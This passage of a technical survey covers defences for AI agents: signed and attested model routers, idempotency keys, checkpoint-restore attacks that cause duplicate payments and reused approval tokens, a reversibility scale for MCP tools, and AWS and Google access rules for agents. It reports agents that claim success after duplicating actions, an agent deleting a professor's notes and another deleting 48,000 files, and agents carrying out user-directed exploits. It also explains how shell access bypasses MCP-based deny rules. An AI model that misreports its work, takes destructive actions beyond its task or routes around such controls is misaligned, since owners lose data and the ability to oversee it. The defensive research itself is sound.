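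A response can also misreport quantities. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official API and compared the number of input tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API. On one question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays might have added hidden instructions to the request or inflated the count, and the customer cannot tell which from the response.

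### Proving where a response came from

An owner can avoid the router problem by connecting directly to the model provider, at the cost of the router's prices and choice of models. An owner who keeps the router needs help from someone else to verify the response:

| Remedy | Whose cooperation it needs | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The model provider | The tool call came from the provider in answer to this request | Whether the call is harmful |
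| Attested router | The router's operator | The router passed the content on unchanged | Whether the provider's answer is right |
| Signed receipt | The provider or another trusted issuer | The issuer vouched for this result | Whether the result is true |
| Reading the state back | The provider, through a way to read it | What a separate route now shows | Hidden copies and later changes |

*Signed responses.* Luo and colleagues propose a system called sign-c, in which software on the model provider's side signs each answer's tool calls and a small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. The signature covers

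b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c contains the tool calls and the reason the answer ended. The function κ puts the data into a standard form, so that harmless changes such as reordered fields don't invalidate the signature. H is a hash function, which turns the data into a short fingerprint. The local program computes b again from what it sent and what it received, and rejects the answer if the two versions differ.

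The session and turn in b prevent the router from reusing an old answer. Including the request prevents the router from changing the question and passing on the model's genuinely signed answer to the changed question. The router could also remove the signature, so the local program must know in advance that answers on this route are always signed. The program must get this information and the provider's public key through a channel that the router doesn't control.

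In tests with the researchers' own relay and signing software, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and accepted all 694 genuine answers. It added about 3 milliseconds to a model call that typically took 18 seconds. The tests did not cover answers that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another's, though routers do both in practice. The signature also does not cover the explanatory text, so a router could still alter that text to mislead a reader.

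The main obstacle is adoption. Luo and colleagues write that a user could adopt sign-c on their own, but the user's program has nothing to check until the model provider's side signs. Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between the model and the client. The relay interfaces that Wu and colleagues tested in October did not support it either.

*Attested hardware* requires cooperation from the router's operator instead of the model provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a router that handles readable content only inside an enclave, a part of the machine that the operator can neither read nor alter. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the exact code running in the enclave. A program on the user's computer sends nothing until that code matches a version whose source code the user, or someone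 the user trusts, has inspected.

The enclave passes requests and answers through unchanged, and can send them only to destinations fixed in the inspected code. The operator still handles login, billing and the choice of account outside the enclave, so users have to trust only 851 lines of code. To test whether coding agents could help inspect that code, the researchers planted ten faults in copies of it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

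AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 3.7 from routing and 2.0 from the protection. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Larger requests were delayed more, by 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. These delays are small compared with a model call that takes a second or longer.

AEGIS blocked all the router attacks that Liu and colleagues described, including the theft of secrets. But the router's operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of an answer, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns. The design also relies on the hardware maker and on the authorities that certify website identities. The prototype protects only one router, so protecting a chain of routers would require every operator to take part. A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, but customers can refuse to use a router that cannot prove what code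 it runs.

*Signed receipts* give an owner evidence to check later or show to someone else. *AEX* (2026) proposes one for AI models, in which a trusted issuer signs a link between a request and the complete output. A router with permission to change the output, for example to convert its format, can sign a record that links the new version to the original. According to the proposal, a receipt does not prove that the output is true, that nobody added a hidden prompt or that a particular model produced it.

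The same limit would apply if a cloud host signed a receipt saying it had deleted a volume. The receipt would prove that the host said so, which could help the customer in a dispute, but it would not prove that the data is gone.

### Reading the state back by another route

An owner can also check a report against a second source, but this works only if whoever might have falsified the report does not also control that source. Wu and colleagues could read the account balance at six relays, and at each one the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. This check did not detect the extra tokens, because each relay supplied both numbers. At one of the relays with inflated counts, the customer was paying for the extra tokens, and only the comparison with the official API exposed them.

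The same principle applies to an agent's actions. Suppose an agent asks an MCP server run by an outside company to delete a file. The owner's software can then check directly with the storage provider whether the file still exists, using its own credential and a connection that bypasses both the MCP server and the model router. This check would reveal if the MCP server had reported a deletion that never happened. Ordinary software should compare the server's report with the provider's record, because an agent that has read a hostile response might misreport the result.

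The provider has to offer a way to read the relevant state, preferably with a credential that can do nothing else. Railway's ordinary tokens cannot be limited this way, so a program that only needs to check whether a volume exists could also delete it.

If the owner doubts the storage provider itself, asking it again through another connection helps little. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a supplier confirming that a payment arrived, or a computer outside the company testing whether a supposedly private file is still public.

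The timing of the second reading also matters, because some services return slightly outdated information and a queued job can change the state just after the check. An owner may need to read the state more than once, especially if the first response was lost and the agent must decide whether to retry.

Even a well-timed reading is better evidence that something exists than that it is gone. If the owner can still download the file, the deletion has failed or has not finished. A "not found" response shows only that the file is no longer available by that route.

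## Undoing and repeating actions: duplicate payments and the reversibility of 536 tools

An agent that doesn't know an earlier request worked may send it again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference for the payment, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service, which Bob controls, and a malformed reply from the service crashes the agent. The agent's software automatically restores it to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it requests the payment again with a new reference. The bank finds no earlier payment with that reference, so it transfers another $500, for a total of $1,000.

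Restoring the checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but does not reverse the payment at the bank. A local control that checks each request separately would allow both payments, since each has the right amount and recipient. The bank's records show two transfers with different references, and each looks legitimate. Bob can repeat the trick, because every crash and restore can produce another payment.

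Many agent products can rewind an agent and have it try again. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports and documentation for 12 of them and found related problems in every one, such as emails sent twice and customers charged twice. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding a session does not undo what the agent did elsewhere.

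### Why a missing answer settles nothing

An agent can face the same problem without a crash. Suppose it sends a payment and gets no answer within the time limit. The request may never have reached the bank. The bank may have made the payment, but its answer was lost. Or the request may still be on its way, and the bank will make the payment later. The agent receives no answer in any of these cases. It may pay twice if it sends the payment again, or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

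The obvious solution is to check whether the payment exists before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this cannot always work, with an argument much like the one about the GitHub merge. Suppose the agent follows a rule that always gets a lost payment made within a time T after the timeout. Write λ for the time a new payment takes to appear in the bank's records, and δ for the time the original request still needs to take effect. If

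δ > T + λ

every check the agent makes before it retries comes back empty, just as it would if the request had vanished. The agent therefore sends the payment again, and then the original goes through as well.

Waiting solves the problem if the bank guarantees that it will carry out or drop every request within a known time Δ. The agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. But few services publish such a limit.

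Li measured how agents handle this on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, which lost, delayed or repeated requests. The 25,930 runs covered nine recent models and three agent programs that people use in practice: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Frontier models that had been told to do everything exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when the service had acted but its reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs. The same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

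A better model therefore helps only when checking can reveal what happened. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Adding software that automatically retried failed requests without telling the agent reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### How idempotency keys prevent duplicates

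An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but paying someone is not. An idempotency key lets a client safely repeat a request that is not idempotent by itself:

1. The client creates a unique key for the payment and saves it.
2. It sends the payment request with the key.
3. The service makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
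4. If no answer arrives, the client sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

If the original request is still on its way when the client retries, whichever copy arrives first makes the payment and the other has no effect. The client can keep retrying until it gets an answer, without finding out what happened to the first attempt. Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key if the amount or another detail has changed. The protection lasts only as long as the service stores the key.

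In Li's experiment, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when agents could attach a key to every request that changed something. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. When software attached the keys instead, every change happened exactly once in 99% of runs. Without keys, even a checker with perfect knowledge of requests in progress reached only 87%, because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice.

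### An agent that writes a new key

These results look much better than the result of Bob's payment, where the bank also checked for duplicates. The difference is that Li's agents could still see the key they had sent, while the agent that paid Bob had lost its key when its software restored the checkpoint.

An ordinary program can safely repeat a request after such a restore if its programmers save the key or have the program compute it the same way each time. An agent writes the request again, and the new version may differ from the old one even with the model's randomness turned off, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. A reference the agent makes up at random will almost certainly differ.

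Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code agent program, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials confirm that the restore causes the duplicate but don't show how often this happens in practice.

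The owner can avoid the problem by having ordinary software create the key. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper around the agent's tools that computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time:

k = hash(agent, action, contents, time slot)

An agent that has forgotten its first attempt would still get the same key if it sent the same contents in the same time slot. But if it rewords the payment's description or retries in the next slot, the key changes and the bank pays again. The formula can also cause the opposite error. If the user wants two identical payments in one time slot, both would get the same key and the bank would make only one.

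For a bill that should be paid once, the owner's software could instead base the key on the invoice number in the company's accounts. That number stays the same however the agent words the request and whenever it retries. The bank still has to accept keys and store them long enough to recognize a retry.

### A single-use approval that comes back

Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer, Alice, asks a company to delete her data. A manager approves the deletion, and the agent receives a token that is supposed to work once. After the agent deletes Alice's data, a dishonest employee rewinds it to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it. The employee then tells the agent to delete another customer's data.

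Whether this works depends on how the service checks the token. A service that checks only the token's digital signature will accept it again, because the signature is still valid. In the experiment, both attempts against such a service succeeded. When the service also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. The service has to keep this list because the employee can rewind anything stored in the agent. A token that also named Alice's account would have protected the other customer if the service had compared that account with the request.

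Restoring a service's database from a snapshot can also erase its record of recent actions. A 2024 bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, describes a single-use token that reappeared after such a restore. A list of used tokens prevents reuse after a restore only if the list wasn't rolled back too.

### A log that survives the restore

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, a proxy between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call and stays in place when the agent is restored. An AI model then compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier response without sending the new call. If the agent has changed something important, such as the recipient, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the agent tries to reuse a spent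 token, ACRFence warns it.

When the researchers published the paper in March 2026, they had tested the attacks but had not built the defence. They acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or an attacker could fool it. The proxy also has to cover every route to the service, and it can replay a response only if it received one. If the connection failed before the bank answered, the log would contain a payment request with an unknown result, and the proxy would need an idempotency key like any other client.

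### Five levels of reversibility

Keys and logs prevent repeats, but the first request may itself be a mistake, and then the owner needs to know whether anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a scale for this in November 2026:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
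| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Committing code in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can reverse or offset the effect | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

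An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- Whoever is acting can put that state back without help from anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the data. Railway later added a 48-hour delay that lets customers undo a deletion themselves. An action's class can therefore change when a provider changes its service, even if the agent's request stays the same.

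The scale measures how far an owner can recover, not how serious the harm is. A payment that the recipient will refund can still leave someone without rent money for a week. The scale also assumes that the tool does what the agent asked, so it doesn't cover cases where a service falsely reports success.

### What 536 tools say about themselves

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They classed 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. So they classed more than half of the 203 tools that have an effect as irreversible.

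Each tool starts in the class of the worst thing it can do, but particular arguments can lower that class. A file-editing tool, for example, has no effect if the agent asks only for a preview. Such rules need care because a database query that begins with SELECT usually just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

MCP lets a tool's maker attach labels, called annotations, that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it deals with the outside world. The researchers translated these labels into their own scale. For a tool missing from their list, their software uses the translation if the labels come from a trusted source, and otherwise treats the tool as irreversible. The researchers could compare the translation with their own class for 481 of the listed tools, and the two differed for 118 (24.5%). The labels were stricter for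 85 of these and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that the researchers considered irreversible were labelled as only reading data.

Some of these differences arise because MCP has no label for an action that someone can offset later, so no combination of labels produces R2 in the researchers' translation. Only 61 of the 118 differences would change whether an agent has to ask for approval. If agents followed the labels, 20 tools would run without the approval that the researchers' classes require, and 41 would need approval that the classes don't require. Under MCP's specification, clients should not trust labels unless they trust the server that supplies them.

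The comparison doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because the researchers' own classes are drafts prepared with AI assistance. The only human reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors, who rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving AI-suggested ratings in batches. Even so, only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

The review's classifications differed most from the draft's for the restorable tools (R1). The review covered all 31 and confirmed only one. Sufi moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking, an owner should not rely on the draft to decide which actions to leave unsupervised.

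### How often a person would have to decide

The researchers also estimated how often their rules would interrupt an agent. They took recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, and counted the calls in R2 or above, which would need a person's approval. The 1,209 harmless runs contained 8,761 calls and would have produced 1,904 requests for approval:

1,904 ÷ 1,209 ≈ 1.57 requests per run

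1,904 ÷ 8,761 ≈ 22% of calls

If each decision took half a minute, a person would spend almost 16 hours approving harmless work. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interruption. The number of approval requests varied with the kind of work, with six for 20 travel tasks and 47 for 21 tasks in the messaging service Slack.

A much simpler rule, which asks before every call that changes something, would have produced 1,895 approval requests, so the five classes saved no effort. This is probably because few of the tools that change something are restorable, and the rest require approval under either rule.

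In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular call. Their five-class rules would have paused that call for approval in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 additional cases depended on treating web page visits as possible leaks once the agent had read private data, a precaution that could be added to the simpler rule without the five classes.

These figures are projections, since nobody approved or refused the calls. The recordings all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

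### Compensation when exact undo is impossible

For actions in R2, the owner can take a further step that offsets the effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem described a systematic way to do this for databases in 1987, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each step with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. The task then ends in one of two ways:

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

or, if it fails after step j,

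T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then finds that the conference is sold out. Cancelling the hotel and then the flight does not fully undo the bookings, because the airline may keep a fee and the hotel may have turned away another guest.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that several agent systems now use this pattern. In one of them, SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. But an agent can carry out a compensating action only if the provider offers one. For example, it cannot cancel a ticket if the airline has no cancellation service. The cancellation is also a request to a remote service, so its response can get lost too. If a refund isn't idempotent, the agent needs an idempotency key to avoid refunding the customer twice.

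A more capable agent cannot remove these losses after the action has happened. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes this argument for cases where users change their minds while an agent is working. It proposes that the agent go back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and keep everything before it. In 1,008 simulated runs, this gave results about as good as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. Reducing the remaining losses requires changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation operation, or putting irreversible steps last.

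POLAR goes further and blocks any action that it can't find a complete way to reverse or offset. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service tasks. It raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored higher on airline bookings with POLAR, but gpt-oss-120B's score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213. This drop shows that a ban on irreversible actions can prevent an agent from doing much of its job. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether the blocked actions were mistakes.

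### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible if it goes to an outsider. An email is better classified by its content. A correction repairs nearly all the harm if an agent sends the wrong time for a meeting, but none if it sends a list of salaries, because the recipient now knows them.

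As with the Cowork leak, deleting the message would not remove any copies. A backup doesn't help either, because the sender never lost the list. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't let an owner lower the class of a disclosure by making a backup beforehand.

Their rule does not account for notifications. If an agent moves a calendar appointment and the calendar service emails the guests, the reversibility class depends only on whether the agent can restore the appointment, even though the guests have seen the change. A stricter reviewer could count the email as a disclosure, and the researchers say this uncertainty explains some of the disagreements in their review.

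### When restoring old data erases new work

Even an exact copy of the earlier state can be dangerous to restore. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent changed it, putting back the old copy removes the colleague's work as well as the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of restoring a file, each on four versions of a test file:

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
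|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the old version with the later edit | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file alone |

In a similar test with a database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would have passed, and the owner could easily have missed the loss. With Git, the usual undo command removed the newest commit, so if a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

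A conditional update avoids this for a single database value. The owner's software saves the old value and later tells the database to restore it only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. This is a precondition like the commit field in a GitHub merge, and it works on a remote service only if the provider supports it. The researchers made the changes one after another, so they did not test what happens when two people write at the same moment.

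Compensation can avoid the same problem if it reverses only the agent's own change. Suppose an agent books one seat on a flight that has 40 bookings, and ten other people book afterwards, bringing the total to 51. To cancel the agent's booking, the airline should subtract one, leaving 50. Restoring the old total of 40 would also erase the other ten bookings.

### A law professor's files

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While Baude was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026).

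Cross (2026) writes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the files survived only because Claude could not reach Dropbox's version history. The recovery is well attested, but this explanation is less certain. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude admitted the deletion before Baude noticed it, then asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try to recover them itself. Claude may have had access to the version history, though its offer doesn't establish this. Nobody has published which version of Claude Baude used or what permissions it had.

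The case does show the value of a history that survives when an agent deletes the current files. Baude could restore the notes without help from Dropbox's staff, which meets the second condition for exact restoration. For stronger protection, the agent's credentials should not allow it to erase the history or shorten how long the provider keeps it. Only the provider can enforce that limit, because the history is on the provider's machines.

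A history stored beside the files gives much less protection. Cross also describes a September 2026 report, not independently verified, about a developer who told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The copy contained a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, and the agent followed it to the original. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, along with the project's local Git history.

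## Services built to recognise and limit agents: AWS access rules and agent-facing interfaces

Some providers now let customers write access rules that treat an agent's requests differently from a person's. AWS has offered such rules since early 2026. They can stop an agent from deleting files that the person it works for is allowed to delete, but only if the agent's request arrives by the right route.

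### One role with two sets of permissions

AWS runs MCP servers that let agents manage a customer's cloud account. AWS launched four of them in preview in late 2025. The most general, AWS MCP Server, can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. It left preview in May 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026).

When a request passes through one of these servers, AWS adds two labels, called condition keys, that the customer's access rules can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the server's name.

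Suppose a developer and their coding agent share a role, a set of AWS permissions, that allows reading and deleting files in Amazon's storage service, S3. The company wants the developer, but not the agent, to be able to delete. It adds one rule that refuses any request to delete a file or a storage bucket if the request came through an AWS-managed MCP server. In AWS, a refusal overrides any permission, so the rest of the role can stay as it is.

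A permitted request, to read a file, takes three steps:

1. The agent calls a tool on the MCP server. A small proxy on the developer's computer signs the call with the developer's credential.
2. The MCP server checks the signature, adds the labels and forwards the request to S3.
3. S3 compares the request with the role's rules. The role allows reading and no rule refuses it, so S3 returns the file.

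If the agent asks to delete the file instead, the first two steps are the same. At the third, one rule allows the deletion but another, which matches the label, denies it, so S3 rejects the request. Because S3 does this check itself, the file survives even if every local control has failed.

### The same credential without the label

Most coding agents can also run shell commands, and the developer's credential is often on the same computer. An agent that runs AWS's command-line program sends its request straight to S3, bypassing the MCP server, a gap that AWS acknowledges.

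| Request under the developer's role | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a file through the MCP server | True | S3 returns the file |
| Agent deletes a file through the MCP server | True | S3 refuses |
| Developer deletes a file directly | Absent | S3 deletes the file |
| Agent deletes a file with a shell command | Absent | S3 deletes the file |

The label does not distinguish between the last two rows. It marks requests that came through the MCP server, but a request without the label could still come from an agent. The agent at PocketOS, for example, called Railway's API directly from the command line.

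AWS recommends giving agents their own roles with fewer permissions. If a role cannot delete files, an agent using it cannot delete them by either route, so the company no longer needs the label to prevent deletion. The label is most useful when an agent uses a person's role, but the agent is also most likely to be able to avoid it in that case.

If only agents use a role, its owner can instead refuse every request that lacks the label. When AWS introduced the labels, it published a rule of this kind that refused operations on EKS, its Kubernetes service, unless the request carried the name of the EKS server. In AWS's rule language, a "not equal" test succeeds when the label is missing, so this rule also blocks people who call EKS directly. A later AWS example adds a condition that limits the refusal to requests from MCP servers. This version suits a role that people share, but the earlier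 one is stronger for an agent's own role because it makes AWS enforce complete mediation, so a shell command that uses that role's credential fails.

AWS also lets an agent connect without a stored AWS credential. The user signs in through a browser and approves the connection, and the agent receives a token for the MCP server. An agent with only this token should be unable to call S3 directly. The owner still has to check whether the role can create new credentials, because the agent might request one through the MCP server and then use it elsewhere.

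Rules like these can also stop working when the provider changes its system. AWS first gave the MCP server its own permissions, which customers could deny to keep agents out. It later replaced those permissions with the labels, and now warns that denials based on the old permissions "no longer have any effect". A customer who missed the change could believe agents were still blocked.

### Labels from the provider and labels from the caller

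An agent cannot forge AWS's MCP labels because AWS adds them after the request has left the agent. Other labels come from the caller, such as the user agent, a line of text that names the program making the request. Access rules can test the user agent of every request to AWS, but AWS warns customers not to rely on it to keep anyone out, because a caller can write any name there.

Customers who run their own MCP servers get no automatic label. They can program the server to add a tag, such as "AI", when it takes on a role. The tag is reliable only if nobody has altered the server and the agent cannot obtain the role without it.

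Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes a way to recognise agents on engineers' laptops. Several coding agents set an environment variable, a named value that the programs they start can read. Claude Code, for example, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. The company's login system can copy this information into the token that the engineer's computer uses for AWS, and AWS then records it in its logs. Steele assumes that agents generally don't try to hide. That assumption is reasonable for working out afterwards which agent removed a bucket, but weaker for blocking agents, because an agent that can run commands could clear the variable before it requests a token.

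Giving each agent its own identity avoids the need to guess. In December 2026, AWS previewed a system that does this with SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS compares a program's actual environment with a template before issuing a short-lived credential. One kind of credential lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours by default, which administrators can shorten to one. The preview works directly with Amazon's Kubernetes service and its hosting platform for agents, but the listed environments do not include developers' laptops.

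AWS also offers virtual desktops on which agents operate ordinary office software. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, describes how AWS authenticates the agent and the employee separately on these desktops and records both. The agent works with the employee's existing permissions, so identifying it separately does not narrow what it may do. The log can show which agent changed a customer's record, and for whom, but it does not prevent the change.

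### Google Cloud's rules for tools

Google Cloud has a comparable system for its own MCP servers. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, a caller needs one permission to call MCP tools and another for the underlying operation, such as reading a dataset's description. An administrator can refuse tool calls based on the service, the tool's name, the application making the call, or whether Google has marked the tool as read-only.

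The read-only rule treats an unlabelled tool as able to make changes and blocks it, which is safer than a rule that acts only on labelled tools. But Google lets administrators attach these conditions only to the permission to call MCP tools. As on AWS, an agent with a credential for the ordinary API can therefore avoid them.

AWS customers can block a single operation, such as deleting a file, whichever MCP tool requests it, while Google customers block whole tools. In Google Cloud's example, an agent looks up population statistics in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and a rule blocks `execute_sql`, a tool that can modify data. That tool can also run read-only queries, so the agent loses those too unless the server offers a separate read-only tool.

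### What a narrower interface blocks

Providers can also build a separate interface for agents that offers fewer operations than the website or the general API. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang and Hu, October 2026) tests whether such an interface protects a service that has security flaws. The attacker in the study is the user, who tells an agent to exploit a flaw the user already knows about.

The researchers collected 44 known vulnerabilities from 12 families of web applications, including online shops and WordPress plug-ins, and built three kinds of agent interface for each application. The first offered each documented operation as a tool. The second offered one tool for each business task, such as placing an order. In the third, the agent wrote a request in plain language, and a model on the server converted it into one of a fixed set of operations with fixed fields. The designers saw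 only ordinary tasks, not the vulnerabilities, so they could not tailor an interface to block them.

The researchers ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. To see whether an attack had worked, they checked the application's data or what the attacker received, rather than relying on the agent's report. They also counted how many of 50 legitimate tasks each interface supported.

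| Interface, used by Claude Code | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Legitimate tasks supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 | 89% |
| One tool per business task | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 | 82% |
| Plain-language request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 | 41% |

The plain-language interface blocked the most attacks, partly because it let agents do less. It also removed more than half of the legitimate tasks.

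All three interfaces supported 21 of the legitimate tasks. Of the 17 vulnerabilities associated with those tasks, 16 and 15 remained exploitable through the first two interfaces, and nine through the plain-language one. In six of the eight attacks that failed against the plain-language interface, the attack reached the right operation, but the server dropped the harmful value because it did not fit any field. A provider may therefore be able to block some attacks by limiting what each field accepts, without removing the task.

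The agents themselves added almost no protection. Claude Code and Codex carried out all 40 attacks allowed by the interface built around business tasks. Grok Build failed at two because it made malformed calls or gave up, and it made similar mistakes on legitimate work. No attack failed because an agent refused it.

In one case, the agent completed an attack that the user had only partly described. A flaw in a practice application let customers claim a refund without returning the item. The user asked only for the final step, which had no effect on its own. The agent looked up the order, started the return that the refund depended on, and obtained the credit.

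These results show why a service must also check permissions for each object. For example, an agent needs a tool for viewing orders, and the interface can attach the user's identity to every call. But the service still has to check whether that user may see the particular order requested. Giving the agent fewer tools does not replace this check, because a request for someone else's order uses the same tool and has the same form as a request for the user's own.

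The researchers built these interfaces themselves and chose known vulnerabilities, so the 91% figure does not estimate how many flaws persist in real agent interfaces. They also turned off the agents' shell and web tools. An agent that could reach the website directly could have bypassed even the narrowest interface.

### Previews and dry runs

A preview shows what a request would do without carrying it out, but previews differ in how much they check. Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, accepts a dry-run option on many requests. EC2 then reports whether the caller has permission, but not what data would be lost, so an agent about to delete the wrong disk would learn only that it is allowed to delete it.

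Kubernetes has a fuller dry run. It puts the request through its usual checks and modifications, then returns the resulting object without storing it, so a reviewer can see changes made by other software.

Even an accurate preview describes only the state at the time it ran. As with GitHub merges, only a precondition can guarantee that the approved change is what takes effect. The provider therefore has to give each preview a version number that the real request can include.

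Previews require the most work from the provider, which has to build a second path through its software that runs the checks but triggers no emails, charges or other side effects. For the owner, a preview adds an extra request and the time someone spends reading the result.

### Limits on spending and speed

In December 2026, AWS previewed Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which sets a dollar limit on what each user, group or role may spend on AI models. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that once the limit is used up, requests stop before they reach a model. AWS logs every change to a limit, and each response shows how much is left.

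This caps spending on the models, but not the cost of what an agent does with their answers. An agent could make one cheap call to a model and then rent a hundred servers, and the limit would not cover the server charge.

A rate limit restricts how many operations a caller can perform in a given time. Suppose a provider allows b deletions at once and r more per hour, and someone stops the agent after t hours. The number of deletions N is then at most

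N ≤ b + rt

With b = 5, r = 10 and half an hour before anyone notices, the agent can delete at most 10 files. This helps against an agent stuck in a loop. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to one request, because the limit restricts only the number of requests and not how much harm each one can do.

The limit also has to cover the whole task, including any sub-agents. If an agent can start k sub-agents and each has its own allowance, the bound becomes k(b + rt). AWS plans to give each sub-agent a separate identity, which improves the records but makes a shared limit more important. The limit can also delay legitimate work, since a large clean-up may need hundreds of deletions and someone then has to raise the limit.

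### Approval outside the agent's reach

A local program usually asks for approval on the same computer where the agent works. A provider can instead ask the person directly, on a page or device the agent does not control.

When an agent first connects, AWS shows the user an authorisation request on its own sign-in page, and the agent gets no token until the user accepts. This approves the connection but not each later action. Revoking the long-lived token prevents new access tokens, but an existing one can work for up to an hour. To stop the agent at once, an administrator has to add a rule that refuses every request from that sign-in session.

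Some services require approval for individual actions. S3 can require a code from a separate device before anyone permanently deletes an old version of a file. The code shows that someone has the device, but it is not tied to a particular file, so a user who types it into a conversation with the agent has approved whatever the agent sends next.

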